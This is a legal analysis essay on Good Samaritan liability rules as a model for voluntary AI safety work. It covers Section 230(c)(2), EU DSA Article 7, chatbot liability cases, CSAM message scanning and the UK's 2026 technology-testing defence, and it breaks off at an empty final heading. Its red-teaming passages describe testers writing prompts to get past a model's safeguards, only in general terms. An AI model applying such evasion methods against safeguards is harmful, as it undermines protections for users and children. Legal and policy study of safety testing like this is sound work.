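# Good Samaritan liability protections as a model for voluntary AI safety work

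## Section 230(c)(2) and the problem it was written to solve

Good Samaritan protection is a rule that someone who takes a protective step in good faith is not legally worse off for it. It began with laws for doctors who stop to help at accidents. Legislatures later gave similar protection to online services that look for and remove harmful material, in Section 230(c)(2) of the US Communications Decency Act and Article 7 of the EU Digital Services Act. Some lawyers, researchers and lawmakers now propose it for companies that test AI systems and try to make them safer. Those companies face two legal risks. A test may itself break the law, for instance if it produces illegal images, and the results of a lawful test may later help a plaintiff show that the company knew of a danger and did too little about it.

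### The duty that comes with helping

American common law imposes no general duty to rescue. A swimmer who watches a stranger drown is not liable, but one who attempts a rescue takes on a duty of care. Under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that many courts follow, a person who undertakes to protect someone else must use reasonable care, and is liable for physical harm if carelessness increased the risk or if the other person was harmed by relying on the help. Section 324A extends the duty to third parties. For example, an insurer that carelessly inspects a factory's machines for the owner can be liable to an injured worker if the inspection increased the danger, if the owner or the worker relied on it, or if the insurer had taken over a safety duty that the owner owed to the workers.

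This is liability for negligence, meaning harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which comes up mostly in claims over defective products, the defendant pays for harm it caused however careful it was. A careful rescuer should win a negligence case, but may first have to go through a trial that a bystander who did nothing would not face.

California addressed the problem for doctors in 1959 with a statute that shielded them from civil damages when they gave care in good faith at the scene of an emergency. Every other state later passed some version of the law, and many versions cover any passer-by who helps.

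Plaintiffs have also used the careless-rescuer theory against online platforms. King & Spalding, a law firm that represented TikTok, describes a suit over content the plaintiffs considered dangerous. The plaintiffs argued that the platforms, by offering a tool for reporting such content, had assumed a duty to handle reports in a particular way. The judge dismissed the first complaint but let the plaintiffs amend it.

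### CompuServe and Prodigy

The online version of the problem first appeared in defamation law. A newspaper that prints a libel is liable as its publisher, much as if it had written the words. A bookshop or newsstand is a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was selling. In the early 1990s courts had to decide whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor.

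*Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned Rumorville, a daily newsletter that subscribers could read in CompuServe's journalism forum. An outside contractor ran the forum, and another company wrote the newsletter. A competitor of Rumorville sued CompuServe over statements in the newsletter. The federal court in New York found that CompuServe had no chance to review the newsletter before it was posted, and compared the service to a library or newsstand. It gave judgment for CompuServe because nothing showed that the company knew or should have known about the statements.

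Prodigy, by contrast, advertised a family-oriented service, published content guidelines, ran software that screened messages for offensive words, and let volunteer "board leaders" delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of fraud. Prodigy told the court that it received some 60,000 messages a day, too many to review manually. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a New York state judge nevertheless held that Prodigy had become a publisher of its users' posts by choosing to exercise editorial control.

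Together, the two decisions made partial moderation the worst legal position for a service. A service that ignored its boards was treated as a distributor, but if it removed some offensive material, it became liable for everything it missed. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit repeated an earlier description of the result as "a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content".

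### The text of (c)(2)

Congress enacted Section 230 in February 1996, and the bill's conference report named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision Congress meant to overrule. In the U.S. Code, the section is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Subsection (c), whose heading includes the words "Good Samaritan", has two paragraphs, and (c)(2) deals with restricting material.

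Section 230(c)(2) covers any "provider or user of an interactive computer service". That term includes any service, system or "access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Access software includes tools that filter, screen, pick or analyze content, so the maker of an internet filter can qualify, just as a social network can. Because the section also covers users, a volunteer who moderates a forum has the same protection as the company that owns it.

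Under (c)(2)(A), such a provider or user is not liable for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict access to certain material. The statute defines neither "voluntarily" nor "good faith". It covers material that the provider "considers to be" objectionable, so a court need not agree with that judgment. The protection applies even if the Constitution protects the material from government censorship.

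The provision lists material that is obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A narrow reading limits that last phrase to material similar to the other items, while a broad reading lets a service remove spam, malware, medical misinformation or anything else it sincerely dislikes.

Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects those who supply others with "the technical means to restrict access" to such material. It was meant for the makers of parental controls and similar filters. It does not contain the words "voluntarily" or "good faith". The provision mistakenly refers to material described in "paragraph (1)", which describes none. According to a note in the Code, Congress probably meant subparagraph (A).

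Both parts of (c)(2) have limits, because Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, including the law on sexual exploitation of children, or on intellectual property and communications privacy law. In 2018 Congress also withdrew Section 230's other protections from certain sex-trafficking claims and prosecutions, but it expressly kept (c)(2)(A) so that sites would not be liable for removing trafficking advertisements in good faith.

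Section 230(c)(2)(A) is a safe harbor, meaning it protects against liability or penalties only if stated conditions are met. Defendants usually raise it as an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. The burden of proof matters in practice. A draft amendment from Senator Warner's office would make a provider that relies on (c)(1) prove its defense by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not).

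### How (c)(1) and (c)(2) divide the work

Paragraph (c)(1) is shorter and has mattered far more in litigation. It forbids courts to treat a provider or user as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". Lawyers commonly call it an immunity, a rule that bars a claim outright, regardless of the defendant's fault. It does not require good faith or list objectionable material.

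Suppose Prodigy deletes a thousand abusive messages but misses the one about Stratton Oakmont. If the brokerage sues over that message, Prodigy can rely on (c)(1), because the claim treats Prodigy as the publisher of a user's words. If a user sues over a deleted message, Prodigy can rely on (c)(2)(A), which was written for such claims. If Prodigy had bought its screening software from another company, that company could rely on (c)(2)(B). Most of the reversal of *Stratton Oakmont* therefore rests on (c)(1), even though the Good Samaritan language is in (c)(2).

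Courts have since also applied (c)(1) to some of the removal decisions that (c)(2) covers. The Ninth Circuit reads (c)(1) to cover all decisions to edit, remove or post material that comes entirely from third parties, so a service that removes a post can often avoid arguing about its motives. The Department of Justice's *Ramseyer Draft Legislative Reforms to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* would have reversed this by making (c)(2) the only protection for removals, which would have put good faith at issue in every such case.

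Neither clause requires a service to moderate anything, since (c)(2) protects services that restrict material and (c)(1) equally protects those that leave it up. Judges sometimes get this wrong. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, Goldman (2026), a law professor who has followed Section 230 cases for many years, criticizes a court that denied protection to a message board because it did not review or edit its users' posts. He argues that a decision to leave a post up is protected as much as a decision to take it down. Congress removed the penalty for moderating without requiring services to moderate. A lawmaker who copied this model for AI would likewise protect voluntary testing without requiring it, and would need another source for a duty to test.

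### Motive, good faith and the cost of a trial

*Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009) tested (c)(2)(B), the clause on filtering tools. Kaspersky's antivirus software blocked programs from Zango, which gave users free videos and games in exchange for viewing advertising. Zango sued for interference with its business. The Ninth Circuit held that Kaspersky provided an interactive computer service, since its customers' software fetched updates from its servers, and that the clause protected the company. The court did not decide whether Zango's programs were objectionable, because Zango raised that argument too late. One judge agreed with the result but warned that the clause, which has no good-faith condition, could let a company block a competitor for its own gain.

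Ten years later, Enigma made that allegation against its competitor Malwarebytes, a security company that had begun to flag Enigma's products as potentially unwanted programs. Enigma said the purpose was to take its customers. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a divided Ninth Circuit held that "otherwise objectionable" does not include material that a provider objects to because it competes with the provider's own. The majority otherwise read the phrase broadly, rejecting Enigma's argument that it covered only sexual, violent or similar material. The dissenting judge found no exception for competitors in the text. The decision made motive relevant under (c)(2)(B), although Congress had not included it there, and made the protection less certain for any company that blocks a rival's product, even for sound technical reasons.

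Motive is expensive to litigate because a plaintiff can ask for internal emails and question employees. Much of the safe harbor's value therefore depends on whether a judge can decide good faith early. In *e360Insight v. Comcast* (2008), a federal judge in Chicago decided it on the written pleadings alone. Comcast had blocked a marketing company's bulk email as spam, and the company argued that it complied with the federal anti-spam statute. The judge held that Comcast could still make its own good-faith judgment, and that the company had not alleged facts that would show bad faith. Enigma's case got further because its complaint alleged a concrete motive.

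In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused Meta's request to review, before trial, rulings in litigation that comprises thousands of suits over its social networks. The court held that Section 230 gives providers a defense to liability but no right to avoid the suit itself, so a provider that fails to end a case early must ordinarily wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. The Tenth Circuit had ruled the same way in 2016. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to...*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that Meta can afford to litigate that long but smaller services cannot.

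The court also offered drafters a lesson by observing that when Congress wants to spare a defendant the trial, it says so plainly, as it did in the PREP Act. That act covers measures against public health emergencies and makes the people it protects "immune from suit and liability".

### Does (c)(2) already cover a chatbot's refusals?

AI developers do a good deal of voluntary protective work. In red teaming, they deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave so they can find and fix its weaknesses. They also use mitigations, which are measures that reduce a known risk of an AI system, such as filters, further training or account monitoring. Some mitigations closely resemble moderation. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and they run separate programs that check a chatbot's answers and block the dangerous ones.

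Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, examined which of the harmful outputs that red teams look for, from false accusations of crime to instructions for weapons, could make a developer liable in the United States. They conclude that protection under Section 230 depends on how the system works. A base model, trained only to imitate the text in its training data, composes new sentences, so in many cases (c)(1) probably does not protect its developer. The developer has a stronger claim if the model is restricted to quoting existing pages verbatim, because the product then resembles a search engine, and courts have generally protected search engines. The claim is also stronger if the model mostly repeats what the user typed. This gives developers a legal reason to prefer some designs over others, whether or not those designs are the safest.

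Henderson and his co-authors also point out that safety training often functions as a content moderation policy and has the same trade-offs. A developer afraid of defamation suits could train a model to write only pleasant things about people. This is much easier than making the model accurate, but it would hide real wrongdoing by public figures. They therefore oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, and want legal rules that encourage investment in particular safety techniques.

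If safety training is moderation, a developer might try to rely on (c)(2) directly, and the text gives some support. Henderson and colleagues think a chatbot that runs on a company's servers almost certainly counts as an interactive computer service, though a model that runs offline on a user's own device may not. More important, (c)(2)(A) refers to "material" and, unlike (c)(1), does not require that someone else provided it. A filter that blocks a recipe for nerve gas before it reaches the user restricts the availability of material the developer considers objectionable, whoever wrote it. A refusal is a harder case because the model never wrote the recipe, so a court would have to accept that declining to create something restricts access to it. A company that sells output filters to other developers could point to (c)(2)(B).

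The decision closest to the question of chatbot filters in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, is *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024). A federal court in California held in that case that a platform does not lose its Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate. However, the case concerned moderation of users' posts, whereas a chatbot's filter works on the chatbot's own text.

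Even if developers won this argument completely, they would gain little. Section 230(c)(2)(A) would defeat a claim by the user who asked for the recipe and did not get it, but hardly anyone brings such a claim. Developers worry about suits from people harmed by an output, often one that a filter missed, just as Prodigy was sued over a message that stayed up. If a plaintiff used the filter as evidence against a developer, the developer could still argue that the suit seeks to hold it liable "on account of" the filter, which (c)(2)(A) forbids. That argument has some force when the plaintiff's case depends on the filter, but the plaintiff usually has a simpler theory, that the developer's product wrote the harmful words.

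### The developer's own speech or product

That theory is the main obstacle under (c)(1) because the clause covers only information from "another" content provider. The U.S. Code defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a developer can lose protection without being the sole author. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, agrees that it does not protect AI companies for what their chatbots write. Some commentators argue that it does, because models reproduce pieces of other people's text. That argument may well be right for a system that only summarizes or quotes, but it fits poorly with an accusation that appears in no source.

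The closest American court ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, where investors who had lost money in a penny-stock fraud alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images in the scammers' ads. In March 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, holding that the language was "still the creation of Meta" even though the scammers had supplied the idea. On the same day he dismissed a companion suit that accused Meta only of amplifying the scammers' own ads. In June he dismissed *Bouck* as well, because federal securities law barred the state-law claims, so the case never went to trial. Goldman (2026) describes these rulings in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

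A second passage in the March ruling comes close to the reasoning in *Stratton Oakmont*. Meta said it had not known about the fraud because software, not a human, had reviewed the ads. The judge answered that Meta had chosen to screen ads by machine and could not use that choice to claim ignorance. Goldman complains that the judge never considered when a machine's scan amounts to knowledge. If other courts follow the ruling, an automated safety check could count against the company that installs it, even when no employee sees a warning.

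Under ordinary negligence principles, efforts to reduce harm can instead help a defendant, even without a statute. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI and, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, treated the company's extensive efforts to reduce such errors as evidence that it had not been negligent. But OpenAI first had to litigate as far as summary judgment, and a state trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

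OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 in that case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that a company that can win on other grounds does not want to risk a bad precedent. Google did not invoke it either when the activist Robert Starbuck sued in Delaware over its chatbots' false claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. Google argued instead about damages, publication and malice. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused in July to dismiss the suit. Courts have few chances to decide whether Section 230 applies in such cases while defendants avoid raising it.

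Plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by treating the chatbot as a defective product, as the mother of a teenager who died by suicide did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The companies replied that a chatbot's words are constitutionally protected speech, but in May 2025 the judge was not persuaded, as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (2025) reports. The parties settled in 2026. A product claim may bring in strict liability, in which case a developer's good faith is no defense. State courts have also narrowed Section 230 for older kinds of service. In April 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts let that state sue Meta over design features of Instagram, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims...* explains.

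According to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output by February 2026. In August, Crowell & Moring still called the question one "of first impression", meaning that no precedent decides it. Miller (2026) reports in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits of Section 230* that a suit three Tennessee teenagers filed in March over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok may produce an answer. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to declare that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Henderson and colleagues noted at the time that the bill could give its opponents a small argument, since nobody would need it if the law were already clear.

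## Article 7 of the EU Digital Services Act

Since the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, EU law has protected online services from liability for their users' material. The protection depends on a service staying neutral and not knowing about illegal material, so a service that searched for such material risked losing its protection. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU addressed this problem in Article 7 when they moved the directive's liability rules into the *Digital Services Act* (2022). Lawyers sometimes call Article 7 a "good Samaritan" provision, as in Linklaters' *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms*. Unlike Section 230(c)(2), Article 7 creates no new protection and only keeps services from losing the existing one.

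### The hosting exemption

The most important existing protection is the hosting exemption in Article 6. A service that stores users' material is not liable for it unless the service knows of specific illegal material or activity and fails to act "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it. The act sets no deadline. In claims for damages, a host can also lose the exemption if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

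A host does not have actual knowledge merely because it knows that some users upload illegal files, according to recital 22, one of the numbered introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law. Under the same recital, a host does not gain specific knowledge just by indexing uploads automatically, offering a search function or recommending material to users.

The exemption applies to any type of liability, whereas Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law. Courts can still order an exempt host to remove content. A host that loses the exemption is liable only if the claimant shows that the host broke some other EU or national law.

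### How a search could forfeit the exemption

An own-initiative investigation is a search for illegal material that a service carries out without being ordered to. A host that conducts one could lose the liability exemption, either because it looks like an active participant or because it gains actual knowledge of illegal material.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with both possibilities in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a dispute over eBay users' sales of goods that infringed L'Oréal's trademarks. It held that a marketplace takes an active role, and so loses the exemption, if it helps sellers by promoting their offers or optimizing how they appear. Hosts could reasonably fear that a court would treat reviewing users' material as similar involvement, much as the New York judge did in *Stratton Oakmont*. The Court of Justice also held that a host can become aware of illegal activity through its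 own investigation.

*YouTube and Cyando* (2021) reduced the fear that looking for illegal content would count as an active role. Copyright owners had sued YouTube and the operator of a file-hosting service over users' uploads. The Court of Justice held that YouTube did not take an active role merely by using technology to detect infringing videos. It also confirmed that a host loses the exemption only if it knows of specific illegal acts. Lawmakers were still negotiating the Digital Services Act when the court ruled, so Article 7 partly confirms existing case law.

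### The wording of Article 7

Article 7 applies to all "providers of intermediary services", which include hosts as well as services that only transmit data or store it temporarily. These providers "shall not be deemed ineligible" for their liability exemptions "solely because" they carry out voluntary searches. The word "solely" limits this protection to the searches themselves. If a marketplace scans its listings for counterfeits and also promotes its sellers' offers, a court must disregard the scanning but may still find that the promotion gave the marketplace an active role. Recital 26 confirms that searching voluntarily does not necessarily qualify a provider for an exemption.

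The provider must act "in good faith and in a diligent manner". According to recital 26, this includes being objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, respecting the rights of everyone involved, and having safeguards against the unjustified removal of legal material. A provider that uses automated tools should take reasonable steps to minimize the tools' errors. Diligence also concerns the quality of the work, whereas good faith under Section 230(c)(2)(A) is mainly about motive. For example, a host that sincerely wants to remove terrorist videos, but uses a filter that mostly deletes news reports, acts in good faith without being diligent.

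Article 7 covers investigations and "other measures" to detect, identify and remove illegal content, or disable access to it. Illegal content is any information that breaches EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or through a related activity such as the sale of counterfeit goods. This is much narrower than the "otherwise objectionable" material in Section 230. Article 7 also covers measures providers must take to comply with EU or national law. Under recital 26, these include measures to comply with the act's rules on how providers enforce their own terms and conditions, so Article 7 also covers some moderation of lawful material.

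Article 7 does not protect a host from a user who sues over the wrongful deletion of a lawful file, the kind of claim Congress wrote Section 230(c)(2)(A) to address. It also does not require anyone to search for illegal content, and Article 8 forbids authorities from imposing a general duty to monitor users' material or look for illegal activity.

### How the diligence condition entered the text

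The European Commission proposed the act in December 2020, with the rule on voluntary searches as Article 6. The condition of good faith and diligence appeared only in the accompanying recital, which did not explain it. The condition's legal force was in doubt because a recital helps a court interpret an article but does not normally add a condition to it.

The final law settled the matter by putting the condition in the article itself. Lawmakers also expanded the recital to explain what diligence involves and to warn providers against using voluntary measures to get around their other duties under the act. They extended the article to cover measures that comply with national law as well as EU law.

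Lawmakers also negotiated over what counts as knowledge. The Council of the EU's *Règlement relatif à un marché intérieur des services numériques* (2022) includes a table of the changes each institution wanted. The Commission's draft named own-initiative investigations as a source of actual knowledge, and neither Parliament nor the Council tried to remove that wording. Parliament wanted to add that providers keep the liability exemption as long as they act on what they learn. The Council wanted to add that general awareness of illegal material is not enough to establish actual knowledge, and its addition survived in recital 22. Lawmakers therefore limited the kind of knowledge that counts against a host, but did not exempt knowledge gained from a voluntary search.

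### A worked example

Suppose a host scans 1,000 files, finds 10 illegal ones and promptly removes 8. Before the scan, it had no specific knowledge and was exempt for all 1,000. Under Article 7, a court may not treat the host as active merely because it scanned the files. If the scan missed an eleventh illegal file, the host remains exempt for that file because it still does not know about it. Prodigy lacked this protection. The host is also exempt for the 8 files it removed, since it acted on what it learned.

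The host loses the exemption for the other two files because it now has actual knowledge of them, and Article 7 does not excuse a failure to act on that knowledge. If the host had never scanned anything, it would still be exempt for both.

The outcome is less clear if the host left the two files up because an employee honestly believed they were legal. In a damages claim, a court would ask whether the facts known to the host made the illegality apparent, so an honest mistake might not protect the host. It is also uncertain whether a host "knows" about a file that its software flagged but no employee opened. The American ruling in *Bouck v. Meta* raised a similar question about automated screening.

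### Does Article 7 remove the disincentive?

The legal scholar Aleksandra Kuczerawy criticized the Commission's draft in the 2021 essay *The Good Samaritan that wasn't*. Critics argue that a host that searches for illegal content still takes on a risk that an ignorant host avoids. A careful host can reduce that risk by removing everything it finds, which encourages it to remove too much. For instance, if a filter flags 30 files and only 10 are illegal, the host may have to pay lawyers to identify the lawful ones. Deleting all 30 is cheaper, and the uploaders of the 20 lawful files are less likely to sue than the victims of an illegal one.

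Article 7's diligence condition should discourage careless deletions, but probably only weakly. A host that deletes carelessly may lose the protection of Article 7 but does not automatically lose the hosting exemption. A court would still have to find that the host took an active role, and after *YouTube and Cyando* it could not find this merely because the host used detection technology.

Defenders of the rule reply that a host should not be free to ignore what it finds. If Article 7 also covered knowledge, a host could discover images of child abuse, leave them online and still claim the exemption, and a victim would have no claim for damages against it. This reply is convincing when the material is plainly illegal, but less so for possible defamation or copyright infringement, where a host may need a court to tell it whether the material is illegal.

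### The *Russmedia* judgment

Article 7 is useful only where the hosting exemption applies, and the Court of Justice limited that exemption in December 2025 in *Russmedia* (C-492/23). An anonymous user of a Romanian online marketplace had posted an ad that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which ran the marketplace, removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. She sued, partly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

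In February 2025, the court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had proposed treating Russmedia as a neutral host that qualified for the exemption, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The court instead held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in its users' ads. The marketplace must identify ads that contain sensitive data before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes or has a legal basis for using it. It must also try to prevent other sites from copying such ads. According to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, the court ruled that a marketplace cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties.

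The judgment applied the e-Commerce Directive, but Linklaters thinks courts will probably reach the same result under the Digital Services Act. If so, Article 7 cannot help a host against a similar data protection claim, because the host would have no exemption to preserve. The duty to check ads before publication also makes some previously voluntary work mandatory.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends. Verfassungsblog (2025) considers both a broad and a narrow reading possible, but thinks either would significantly weaken the protection of hosts. Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, warns that the ruling gives platforms a reason to remove far more lawful speech. VISCHER's *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025), a law firm's analysis, argues that those who think the ruling ends the hosting exemption have misunderstood the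 court's reasoning. The narrower reading fits the facts better, since the case concerned sensitive personal data in an ad and not, for example, counterfeit goods or pirated films.

### Hosts of AI models and developers of AI models

The Digital Services Act defines hosting as storing information supplied by a user at that user's request. The definition fits a site such as Hugging Face, where developers upload AI models for others to download. If the site scans uploaded models for malicious code and removes what it finds, Article 7 should prevent a court from treating it as active for that reason. The site could still lose the liability exemption for a model it knew was illegal and left online, as it could for any other file.

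Article 7 fits safety testing less well because its voluntary part covers only searches for illegal content, and many dangerous models are lawful. A site that tests whether an uploaded model gives useful advice on making weapons may be looking for a danger that no law prohibits. This test probably would not make the site an active party, but Article 7 does not guarantee that.

The exemptions may not cover harmful text that a developer's own model produces, because recital 18 excludes information that comes from the provider itself. A chatbot's user supplies the prompt, but the developer's system composes the answer. As under Section 230, the developer has a better argument if the chatbot only repeats or quotes existing text, since recital 28 lists search engines among the services that may qualify for an exemption. For a newly composed libel, the developer probably has no exemption, so Article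 7 would not affect its liability, however carefully it had tested the model.

Some companies both host and generate content. The social network X, for example, hosts users' posts of images made by the company's own chatbot, Grok. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU. X has these duties because it is a very large platform, so the Commission can enforce them without deciding whether a chatbot's answers qualify for the hosting exemption.

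### When the search itself may be unlawful

Article 7 also does not make a search lawful if another law forbids it. The Digital Services Act leaves in force the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. Companies' responses to the directive are the best available evidence of how they act when voluntary detection becomes legally risky, though that risk came from privacy law rather than from losing the hosting exemption.

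Many companies scan messages for child sexual abuse material, often by comparing images with digital fingerprints of known material. On December 21, 2020, a change in the definition of electronic communications services brought webmail and messaging apps under the ePrivacy Directive, which contained no specific exception for this scanning. Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Roblox and Yubo said they would continue scanning, but Facebook, by far the largest source of reports of such material, switched off its scanning tools in the EU.

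American law requires companies to report CSAM they discover to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police worldwide. According to NCMEC (2022), reports related to the EU fell by 46% in the first three weeks after the change, and by 58% over the first 18 weeks. The annual total for the EU fell from 1,046,350 in 2020 to 555,831 in 2021, while reports worldwide rose by 35%. NCMEC acknowledges that other factors can affect the numbers, but the timing and the opposite worldwide trend make the legal change the most likely main cause.

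In July 2021 the EU adopted Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary derogation (exception) that allowed the scanning under certain conditions. Lawmakers later extended it to April 3, 2026. Parliament rejected a further extension on March 26, and the derogation expired. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against CSAM, said in *‘Irresponsible failure’* that scanning messages was now illegal, but companies could still be liable under the Digital Services Act if they failed to remove illegal material.

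This time the largest companies kept scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap promised in a joint statement to continue their voluntary work (Microsoft, *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety in the face of European Union inaction*, 2026). Germany's federal police still received more than 10,000 reports a month, though they had predicted a drastic fall (Meister, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, 2026). The number fell slightly, but the police said it often fluctuates and that they could not establish a concrete link to the expiry. Only a little over half of the reports concerned material potentially criminal under German law.

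*Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, from the center-right EPP Group in the European Parliament, gives a much higher estimate of up to 55,000 missed reports a day, or about 20 million a year. That is close to NCMEC's worldwide total for 2020, when reports related to the EU averaged about 2,900 a day. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the German figures.

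Meister concludes that the derogation was unnecessary because the companies relied on other legal grounds, such as the Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. EU lawmakers thought that, without a derogation or a national exception, companies could not rely on the GDPR alone to keep scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap were willing to take the legal risk for a few months, but a company that could not afford a long legal dispute might not be, and even Facebook was unwilling to in 2020.

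Parliament and the Council restored the derogation in July 2026, and it is due to last until April 2028. Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, identifies the new law as Regulation 2026/1881. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the regulation does not apply to end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal.

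The conditions are more detailed than those in Article 7. Under the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), companies must use the least intrusive technology available, assess its effects on privacy and publish its error rates. A human must confirm any newly detected material before the company reports it. Lawmakers attached these conditions because scanning interferes with the privacy of every user, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong.

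## Making the act of safety testing lawful

A company that scans messages for CSAM may breach privacy law, but one that tests whether an AI model can produce CSAM may create the illegal material itself. The most direct way to find out whether a determined user could get CSAM out of an image generator is red teaming, in which a tester writes prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards. If 20 of 1,000 prompts work, the developer learns of 20 weaknesses to fix but may have committed a crime in producing each image.

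In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offense to make an indecent photograph of a child, or a computer-made image that looks like one. Having a legitimate reason is a defense to possessing or sharing such images, but not to making them. Another defense covers making images when this is necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer testing whether its model can produce such images could try to rely on that defense, but might find out only at trial whether it applies. In November 2025 the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* described companies as "legally blocked" from such testing, or at significant legal risk if they tried it.

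Most companies have therefore used indirect methods, which the UK's AI Security Institute calls imperfect in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child abuse, suggests, for example, that if a model can produce both images of children and images of nude adults, testers should assume it can combine the two. Removing one of these categories from the training data may not make the model safe, however. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describes preliminary research by Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University and her colleagues. They filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. A developer that filters its training data therefore still needs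 a direct test to know whether the filtering worked.

### The UK's technology testing defence

The UK addressed this problem in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, 2026. The bill originally let a minister authorize tests only for child sexual abuse. In November 2025 the government widened the power to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent, as the responsible Home Office minister explained in the *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). The wider power also covers text, such as a chatbot's advice on how to groom a child.

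Section 111 lets the Secretary of State, a senior minister, create defenses for people the minister has authorized to carry out "technology testing activities". These include investigating whether someone built or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, as a charity might do with a program found on an offenders' forum. They also include testing whether a technology could produce such material, which the developer of a general image generator needs to do. The definition also covers acts done "in connection with" a test, so regulations could protect a tester who stores the results for analysis.

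Section 112 lists the offenses for which the minister can create a defense. For England and Wales they include:

- making, sharing or possessing indecent images of children
- possessing other prohibited images of children, or a manual on abusing them
- possessing extreme pornography
- sharing intimate images of adults without consent, or creating fake ones
- making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce child abuse images.

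The last offense is new and carries up to five years in prison, but it had not come into force by August 2026. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists.

Section 112 does not list one offense that could matter to testers. Since June 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images. A tester who retrains a model to see how easily it becomes a "nudify" tool arguably commits this offense, though someone who only runs another company's tool does not. The tester could raise the defense that they took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the tool without the pictured person's consent. The minister can also add the offense to the list by regulation.

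The act does not say who qualifies as a tester. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as candidates, and the AI Security Institute expects the minister to authorize only a small number of organizations. This is closer to a license than to a Good Samaritan law. A doctor who stops at an accident needs nobody's permission, but a university laboratory without the minister's authorization could still be prosecuted, however good its motives and methods.

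Regulations and the minister also set the conditions, and the minister may charge fees and suspend or withdraw an authorization. Regulations can make a breach of conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not individual authorizations. The AI Security Institute and the Home Office plan to consult experts on how to prevent leaks of illegal images, set limits on the tests and protect the researchers who have to look at the results. The government promised the House of Lords "rigorous oversight" and mandatory safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

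Sections 111 and 112 came into force on June 29, 2026, but they only let the minister create the defense through regulations. The UK Government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the power in the same way, and the minister does not appear to have made any regulations yet. Until the regulations are in place, a developer that generates an illegal image during a test has no more protection than before. Even then, the protection will apply only to criminal charges, and neither section prevents a victim from using the test results in a civil suit.

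### Should testing be a duty?

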